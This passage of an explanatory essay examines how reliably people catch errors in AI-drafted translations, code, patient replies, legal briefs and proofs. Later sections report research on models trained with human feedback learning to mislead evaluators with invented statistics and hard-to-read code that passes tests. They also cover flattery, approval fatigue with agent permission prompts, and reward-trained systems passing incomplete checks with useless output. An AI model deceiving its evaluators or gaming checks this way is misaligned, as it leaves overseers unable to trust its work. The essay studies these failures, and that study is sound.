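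When a critic finds a third of the faults, the timing of its comments matters a great deal. Suppose reviewers find half of the faults unaided and accept 89% of the faults that the critic flags. If they see the comments first and then find only 22% of the remaining faults, as Tufano's developers may have done, the final review contains about 44% of the faults, which is fewer than with no critic at all. If they finish their own review first and the critic is equally good at finding what they missed, the figure is about 65%. It would still be 50% if the critic found nothing new. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review first but didn't test this, and the best evidence for it is still Kunar's mammogram experiment.

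Adding AI reviewers helps less than their individual results suggest. *A Governance Methodology Layer* reports a small test on five of the project's own files, in which one AI review found 57% of the defects and a panel of three found 84%. Three independent reviews that each found 57% would together have found 92%. AI reviewers, like human second readers, tend to miss some of the same errors.

### Measuring catch rates on AI-written code

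The most important result from post-editing is that reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors as drafts become more fluent. This probably holds for code too, since tests and better models both remove the obvious faults first, but none of the experiments described here tested it. People wrote the programs in Tufano's experiment, and those in Vasconcelos's contained obvious errors, such as commands that don't exist in Python. The experiments also didn't test whether long use of AI makes experienced code reviewers less skilled, although the trial with programmers learning a new library suggests that newcomers who use AI get too little practice at finding faults.

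Code can be checked by running tests, a tool that translation lacks. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Biolo, Tezza and colleagues plan to have 60 freelance developers repair security flaws with and without AI help. The developers can run one set of tests as often as they like, while a hidden set runs only when they submit. A repair that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test, visible or hidden, counts as a "fake fix". In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs made without AI and none of the 16 made with AI were fake fixes, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

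A software company could use hidden tests to measure how well its reviewers catch faults. It would collect AI-written changes that passed the visible tests but later proved faulty, and write a hidden test for each fault. It would also prepare a clumsy version of each change, with the same fault but poor names and an awkward layout, and randomly give each reviewer one of the two versions. A fault would count as caught only if the reviewer's corrected code passed the hidden test, so nobody would have to judge whether a vague comment had identified the problem. If reviewers caught fewer faults in the tidy versions, good style would be hiding faults in code as fluency does in translation. As with planted errors, a reliable comparison would take several hundred attempts, and the hidden tests would cover only known faults.

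## Editing text drafted by AI

Translators can check a draft against the source text and programmers can run tests, but someone editing an AI-drafted letter often can do neither. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to draft a reference for a former employee. The draft says that she worked at the company for six years, that she holds an accounting certificate, and that the manager recommends her "without hesitation". The manager can check the first claim in the personnel file and the second with the body that issues the certificate. Only the manager can judge the third, and may not have decided how warmly to recommend her before reading the draft.

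An editor therefore has to check a draft against records, against the world or against their own intention. Most texts need a mixture.

| Text | What the editor can check it against | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a report | The report | Which points matter most |
| Reply to a patient | The patient's message and medical record | What this doctor would advise |
| Legal brief | Published court decisions | Whether the argument is a good one |
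| Advertisement | The product, and later the number of clicks | Whether another version would have done better |
| Opinion piece | The writer's own views | Whether the writer held them before seeing the draft |

Of the entries in the table, a summary is the most like a translation. Further down, errors become harder to define, so the catch rate becomes harder to measure. Fact-checking is the minimum for the EU AI Act's exemption for reviewed text. It would cover the six years and the certificate, but not the phrase "without hesitation".

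### Doctors editing replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through online patient portals, and AI systems now draft some of the replies. This is the closest parallel to post-editing that researchers have studied, because a professional checks a complete draft and sends it under their own name.

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors doctors catch in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 replies to fictional patients, and that four of the replies contained errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's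 diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors caught about a third of the errors, and at least 13 of them missed each one. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Their catch rate was similar to the French students' on the plain GPT-5 draft, even though they were practising doctors working in their own field.

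Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the message but left the error in. A log of edits would have recorded these messages as reviewed. Of the doctors, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That may be part of the explanation, but more than one draft in five was wrong, so errors were not rare. In the two most dangerous errors, the draft failed to tell the patient to seek urgent care. A doctor could notice this omission only by working out from the patient's message what the reply should contain.

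No doctors answered the same messages without a draft, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug anyway.

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) compared edited drafts with doctors' own replies. They used GPT-4, now long obsolete, to generate 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, and an oncologist corrected the questions for realism. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered 26 questions each as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were fit to send.

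The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Editing shortened the drafts by about 5%, leaving them nearly five times as long as the doctors' own replies. In their own replies, the doctors more often told the patient to come in or said what they would do next. The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions in case things got worse, and the edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts.

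Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited the model's drafts, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues see this consistency as a possible benefit, but also as a sign that doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using its draft to express their own. Translations by different people also become more alike when the translators start from the same draft. Agreement is useful if the draft is right, but several doctors may give the same bad advice if it is wrong.

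A less worrying explanation is that the doctors left harmless advice in place because deleting it took effort. However, they judged that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. Urgency is closely tied to the advice that the drafts tended to lack. The published results don't include how many of these dangers remained after editing, so they can't be used to calculate what share the doctors caught.

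Researchers could fill the gaps in each design by combining the two. They could randomly assign doctors to write or edit replies to the same messages, then count how many in each group fail to send the child to hospital. The difference would show how many failures the draft causes.

### What happens in clinics

Doctors at work can ignore an AI draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that adoption was also low in live trials,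 where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts.

The option to reject drafts is a safeguard that Biro's doctors didn't have in the same form, because their task was to review each one. However, it works best on visibly bad drafts. A doctor may discard a rambling reply but accept a fluent, mistaken one about a stomach bug.

The time savings are small or uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports research at New York University in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel. In a larger study, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It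 can't always think like one* explains that the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers compared the drafts with what doctors would write, which measures editing time only indirectly, and in translation the amount of editing turned out to be a poor guide to the time it takes.

Newer models produce drafts that clinicians like better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the records company Epic scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, Epic's drafts scored 2.38 and the others about 1.4.

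These ratings don't establish that the finished replies would be safer, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that they do. A clinician who overlooks an error will also expect to spend no effort correcting it. A clinic that switches to a better model should therefore repeat Biro's test with the new drafts, using errors the new model has actually made.

### Writing first or editing first

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with and without a language model, then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks. Clicks provide a measure of quality for text that has no correct version. Some participants used the model as a "ghostwriter", which did most of the writing, and others used it as a "sounding board", which gave feedback on their own drafts.

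The ghostwriter had no significant benefit overall and made the experts' advertisements worse. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and made their content more similar to the experts'. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* attributes the ghostwriter's poor results to anchoring, based on an analysis of the texts.

Green's translators, by contrast, produced better work when they had a draft. One likely reason for the difference is that a translator is trying to reproduce a meaning that already exists, and a competent draft gets much of it right, while an advertiser needs an idea that stands out. An expert who polishes a model's ordinary idea may never think of the better one they would have had alone, and checking the draft for errors would not reveal the loss.

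Clicks don't measure whether an advertisement is true, and a current model might do better as a ghostwriter than the early ones tested. Still, unlike studies of translation, this experiment measures a harm from anchoring that is separate from uncorrected errors. It also supports having people do their own work before they see the machine's, as Kunar's experiment with mammograms did.

But writing first may not be enough. The Boston oncologists had already answered their patients' questions, and their edited replies still resembled GPT-4's drafts. In the second stage they edited GPT-4's draft, whereas a writer who asks AI only for feedback keeps editing their own text. Which text a person edits may matter as much as which came first. The manager could write a rough reference and ask the AI system what is unclear or missing, instead of asking it for a polished replacement.

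### Opinions and similarity

When a draft expresses an opinion, anchoring can change what the writer says they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that it had also shifted the writers' own opinions.

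The survey is better evidence of anchoring than the edit counts from translation, which could be low either because translators changed their minds or because they wanted to save typing. Jakesch and colleagues asked people for their views after they had finished writing, when copying the assistant no longer saved effort. People may have persuaded themselves by writing an argument, but the assistant would still have steered them towards it. The experiment doesn't show how long the shift in views lasted, and an assistant not set up to take sides may have a weaker effect.

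*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how such influence could arise without deliberate slant. Writers who worked with AI suggestions moved from drawing ideas from their own memory to evaluating and elaborating on the system's ideas. A post-editor does much the same, but can return to the source text to check what the author meant. The manager writing the reference has only their memory of the employee, which the phrase "without hesitation" may already have influenced.

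*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises research in which paragraph-length suggestions affected writers' opinions more than shorter ones, which is a reason for caution about complete drafts. It also cites Padmakumar and He, who found that the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. This fits the results from translation, where texts edited from the more varied French draft kept almost all of its extra variety. An organisation that wants less uniform writing may achieve more by changing the drafts than by telling people to edit more.

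In post-edited translations, the small loss of variety is mostly harmless because the source text determines the meaning. Uniformity does more harm in applications, essays or public comments, where readers want to know how people differ. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that suggestions pulled writers towards one culture's style. Studies of translation and of original writing use measures that differ too much to show whether AI makes original writing more uniform than it makes translations.

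*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats distortion as a change in how readers perceive the writer and the writer's opinions. This suggests a test for a manager editing an AI-drafted job reference. Before opening the draft, the manager writes down one sentence about the employee, such as "careful, but often late". A colleague who hasn't seen that sentence then reads the finished reference and says what it implies about the employee. If the colleague doesn't mention lateness, the draft has probably changed the manager's message.

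### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. Invented cases keep reaching judges, even though anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two and usually get a clear answer.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely used count of court cases involving material invented by AI. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It grew from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 worldwide by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The count can't give an error rate because it omits both the fakes that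 nobody noticed and the number of AI-assisted filings that were sound.

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major. The recent figures will probably rise as he adds earlier cases. His list grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, but the fourth quarter had only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions must date from before October. If Charlotin is right about the cause, the drafts have improved and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

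These failures differ from the missed translation errors. A post-editor can compare "need not" with the German and still miss the mistake, but someone who searches for a non-existent case will find nothing. People don't search, though, and they may have several reasons.

Some lawyers didn't know they needed to check AI's output. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* describes one who told a court he hadn't verified his quotations because he didn't know that AI often invents sources. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found the same misunderstanding in many. Lawyers facing a penalty have a reason to claim ignorance, so these statements probably overstate it.

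Time and money also affect how well drafts are checked. Of the 129 firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Such firms dominate the American profession, so the figure doesn't prove that they are more careless, but they have fewer people to share the checking. A second reader also needs enough time to read the draft. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. A third, who took responsibility for the errors, said he had received the brief at the last minute.

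Checking citations is difficult for some people. Of the 1,492 American cases in October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People without a lawyer may not know where to look. Even the lawyers in the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, blamed a limited research subscription. When the court questioned their citations, they went back to ChatGPT instead of an independent source and submitted copies of the decisions, which it had also invented.

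As a rough calculation, suppose a brief has 20 citations that take two minutes each to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $200. Among the 158 American lawyer cases with a recorded sum, the median was $3,000, including both fines and fees. If being caught cost nothing more, checking would be worth the money only if the chance of filing a fake citation and being caught exceeded about one in 15. If suspension, lost clients and embarrassment brought the cost to $50,000, a chance of one in 250 would be enough. Penalties that large ought to persuade a lawyer who knows how often AI invents cases, but they do little to sway one who believes it never does.

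Penalties alone haven't solved the problem. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes a law librarian who is surprised that lawyers still make the mistake after so much publicity. Lawyers also had a duty to file accurate documents long before AI. But more lawyers use AI each year, so penalties could be having some effect even if the number of cases is rising.

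Scientists also fail to check that cited sources exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Authors, reviewers and editors could all have looked up the references, but each may have assumed that someone else had.

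A firm can make the check hard to skip by requiring a copy of each cited decision, downloaded from a court or legal database, before anyone files the brief. Software can also search for every citation. Neither measure establishes that a real decision supports the argument. The brief in *Mata* invented some cases and misrepresented real ones. To find a misrepresentation, a lawyer has to read the decision and compare it with what the brief says about it. Like a post-editor with a fluent draft, the lawyer needs time, attention and a reason to look.

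## Checking work the reviewer could not have done

A post-editor could have translated the text without the machine, and most of the programmers, doctors and lawyers in the last two sections could have written their own code, replies and briefs. People who supervise very capable AI systems often could not have done the work they check. Post-editing is weakest as a precedent for them, because a reviewer usually recognises an error by knowing what the right answer looks like. The closest case in translation is people who cannot read one of the two languages.

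### Readers who do not know the source language

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures each message described. Two of the translations contained errors. *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the one of a floor.

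Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error, those with some Spanish noticed only fluency errors, and the 63 with no Spanish noticed none, even though some of the English was plainly odd, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Xiao and colleagues conclude that the visitors with no Spanish didn't particularly trust the translations but didn't know how to judge them. After a misleading translation had cost them points, visitors more often tried comparing the translation with the Spanish, which didn't help those who knew little Spanish.

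The experiment spread 63 people over three kinds of error, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot them. The visitors also had nothing at stake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will catch even the errors that show in the translation.

### Three ways to check an unreadable translation

The opposite case is more common in hospitals, where staff write in their own language and can't read the translation. Suppose an English-speaking nurse writes "You must not take these tablets before meals", and a machine translates it as *Sie müssen diese Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen*. To an English speaker, *müssen nicht* looks like "must not", but it means "do not have to".

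The nurse could have a machine translate the German back into English, which is called back-translation. If it returns "You do not have to take these tablets before meals", the error is obvious. But a system that confuses the two verbs in both directions may return "You must not", which hides the error. Back-translation can also raise a false alarm, because the correct German, with *dürfen nicht*, might come back as "You need not take these tablets", the same mistake as in the leaflet. According to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), a review of research on non-professional users, people often rely on back-translation for reassurance, but its soundness remains debated.

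Quality estimation software compares the English and the German directly, without back-translation. It gives the nurse a score or a label, but usually no hint of what is wrong.

A newer method asks the same questions of both texts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English sentence, and another model removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
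2. A language model turns the facts into questions, such as "May patients take the tablets before meals?"
3. It answers each question once from the English original and once from a back-translation of the German. Here the answers would be "No" and "Yes".
4. The nurse sees the pairs of answers in a table, or software combines them into a score.

The table shows the nurse which details to check, but it can't reveal an error that the back-translation has hidden. Ki and colleagues think a good translation system is unlikely to hide errors this way and will at worst add false alarms.

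A nurse who catches an error with one of these methods cannot correct the German, and can only reject the translation by withholding it or sending it to someone who reads German.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with quality labels. They took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, favouring complex and ambiguous ones, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated how much harm each could do. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided which translations they would give to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation (35 physicians) or a label from quality estimation software (30).

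Nine of the mistranslations carried at least a moderate risk. Mehandru and colleagues published the results for six of them.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk | Rejected with back-translation | Rejected with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving after a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
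| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

On average, physicians rejected 87% of these translations when given back-translations and 46% when given quality labels. The labels explain much of the gap. The software gave its lowest label to only two of the nine risky translations, one of which was the sentence about epilepsy. It labeled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning, and many physicians evidently believed it.

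Only 31% of the physicians who used back-translation correctly judged a sentence about avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin, where the risk was mild. Back-translation also didn't significantly improve physicians' decisions overall, on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most. Quality labels did improve them, because physicians with labels were better at accepting the 15 adequate translations. The back-translation group's apparent skill may therefore have been partly general suspicion, since an awkward back-translation makes a good translation look bad too.

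Which method is better depends on the harm its mistakes cause. For discharge instructions, the back-translation group made the less harmful kind of mistake, because sending a sound translation to an interpreter wastes some time, while a wrong antibiotic dose can injure someone. The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels, rating them 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for back-translation. In the United States, neither method would satisfy the rule that a qualified human translator must review critical health texts.

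### Testing question tables

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested the question table on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. They read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, half of which were unsafe to share, and decided whether each translation was good enough to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They then decided again with one of four kinds of help.

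| Help | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong | Rated helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect words marked in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

Guessing would have been right half the time. Every aid except the marks improved results significantly, and the marks were on words that participants couldn't read. The difference between question tables and back-translation could be due to chance. Participants found the explanations just as helpful as the tables, but explanations more often led them to abandon a correct decision. Someone who can't check a plausible explanation will find it hard to reject, whereas a back-translation or a table leaves the comparison to the reader.

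Even with help, participants were mostly better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The test may also make the question table look more useful than it is, because the sentences came from a collection of artificial errors that Ki and colleagues had used to choose the best version of AskQE.

On real machine errors in biomedical texts, AskQE's score led to the right decision to accept or reject a translation 76% of the time in a simulation without human readers, compared with 69% for a score based directly on back-translation. But on a scale from 0 to 1, AskQE's average score was 0.74 for translations with no errors and 0.69 for those with critical ones, so the score for a single sentence means little. The system detects altered meanings well but changes of intensity poorly, such as "small" becoming "very small". Ki and colleagues class these changes as minor, though they might not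 be minor in a dosing instruction.

### When training rewards convincing answers

The nurse at least knows what the German should mean. Someone who asks an AI system a question they can't answer themselves has no source text to check the answer against, and the system may have learned to sound convincing.

Translation systems became fluent by learning from human translations. Their developers generally didn't reward them for getting errors past post-editors. Many language models, however, are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both.

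Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small models that are long obsolete. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the text but only three minutes, and reading it all would take about fifteen. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

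After the training, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was rarely more correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models invented more believable statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

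This is worse than the result for Yamada's students, who caught a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft but still left fewer in the text. In the reading task, about half of the answers were wrong both before and after training. At the second pair of approval rates, out of every 100 answers, evaluators would have accepted about 23 wrong ones before training and 35 afterwards.

Later work has cast doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the training program had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings was never given the texts, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When the three researchers repeated one version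 of the reading task with full texts, a newer model and some other changes, correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the other version of the reading task or retrain the programming model. The finding that evaluators made mistakes is therefore unchallenged, but it is doubtful that normal training would have produced such misleading models. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the texts to imitate people who have no time to check a long reference. If so, the two experiments are consistent, because the model learned to persuade when the source of its rewards couldn't check the text and to answer correctly when it could.

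Other research supports the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. People could notice the flattery, and so complain about it, more easily than a well-argued mistake.

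Translation may not stay exempt, because language models that translate have often been trained with RLHF. An agency that retrains its system on post-edited texts also trains it to treat every error its reviewers missed as correct.

### Approving what an agent does

Oversight can fail even when the reviewer has the knowledge to judge the work and has not been persuaded to approve it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can request permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

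The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which is more telling. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. A single command gives them much less to compare, and they may see hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

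Anthropic also ran a test with a planted error. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Unlike the post-editing experiments, this one tested rare errors, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Research on vigilance would predict the result. But because each tester saw only one such command, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were also working on someone else's project and may have cared less than they would about their own. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing these approvals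 with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure.

Since the commands were clearly dangerous, most of these misses probably came from inattention rather than inability. Making fewer, more important requests may help people who have stopped reading, but it won't help someone who doesn't understand the command.

### Grading by people who know the work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on work its own staff can judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they grade by the standards they expect of human colleagues. They say this takes more effort than most standard benchmarks, which software can often grade.

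*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore did not show a difference that people who knew the work considered large. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

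Epoch's graders are much like post-editors, because they do these tasks themselves. That makes their judgements credible, but the method will become less reliable if models produce research plans that the graders could not have made. A grader might then mark down a good idea because it is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because it sounds impressive.

Another AI system could do the grading, and critics such as CriticGPT have found faults that people missed. But Hong found that models ranked their own output above better human work. Two human readers often miss the same errors, and a critic and the system it checks may do so too. A person who couldn't have done the work will struggle to notice those errors.

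### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has a better solution, because software can check a proof that no person has read. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds.

What the software can't know is whether the theorem is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

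```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement omits the condition that a, b and c must be greater than zero. In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so the statement is false because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. An AI system could refute it in a line or two, and Lean would rightly accept the refutation, but this would not disprove Fermat's theorem.

Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is much like post-editing. The mathematician's theorem is the source text, the Lean version is the draft, and the missing condition is an accuracy error in a fluent sentence. But the reviewer only has to check a few lines and the definitions they depend on, even if the proof is thousands of pages long. Those definitions need care because a familiar formula can have an unfamiliar meaning. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers (ℕ). The reviewer should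 also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, in case the proof assumes something it shouldn't.

A reviewer can check a statement by trying a few small numbers, including zero, which would have exposed the error above. Two mathematicians can also formalise the theorem separately and have Lean check a proof that their versions are equivalent. They could still share a misunderstanding, but a slip by one of them would show up. The reviewer has to understand the question thoroughly, but needn't be able to find or follow the proof.

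### Other work that could be divided this way

The division works when people can write a complete description of what they want that is much shorter than the work itself, and software can test the result against that description. Few kinds of work meet all of these conditions, but many meet them in part.

| Work | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sorts a list | Whether the output is in order and has the same items as the input | Whether users want that order |
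| School timetable | Whether any teacher or room is double-booked | Whether the rules cover everything that matters, such as walking time between buildings |
| Company accounts | Whether the totals agree and every payment has an invoice | Whether the invoices are genuine |
| Translated medicine leaflet | Whether the numbers and product names match | Whether a prohibition is still a prohibition |
| Research plan | Whether the budget adds up | Whether the question is worth asking |

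A useless program can satisfy an incomplete requirement. If the sorting program's output only has to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. A human programmer would be unlikely to write that, but a system trained with rewards for passing the check might. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, and it became good at passing simple tests.

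The division saves little work for a translated leaflet, because the requirement is the whole source text and no software can reliably confirm that the meaning is the same. Hardly anyone could write down the requirement for a research plan. An organisation can still use software to check some parts, such as the calculations and whether each quotation appears in its source. Its experts then have more time to judge whether the report has picked out the right findings, one of the things Epoch's graders found the models did badly.
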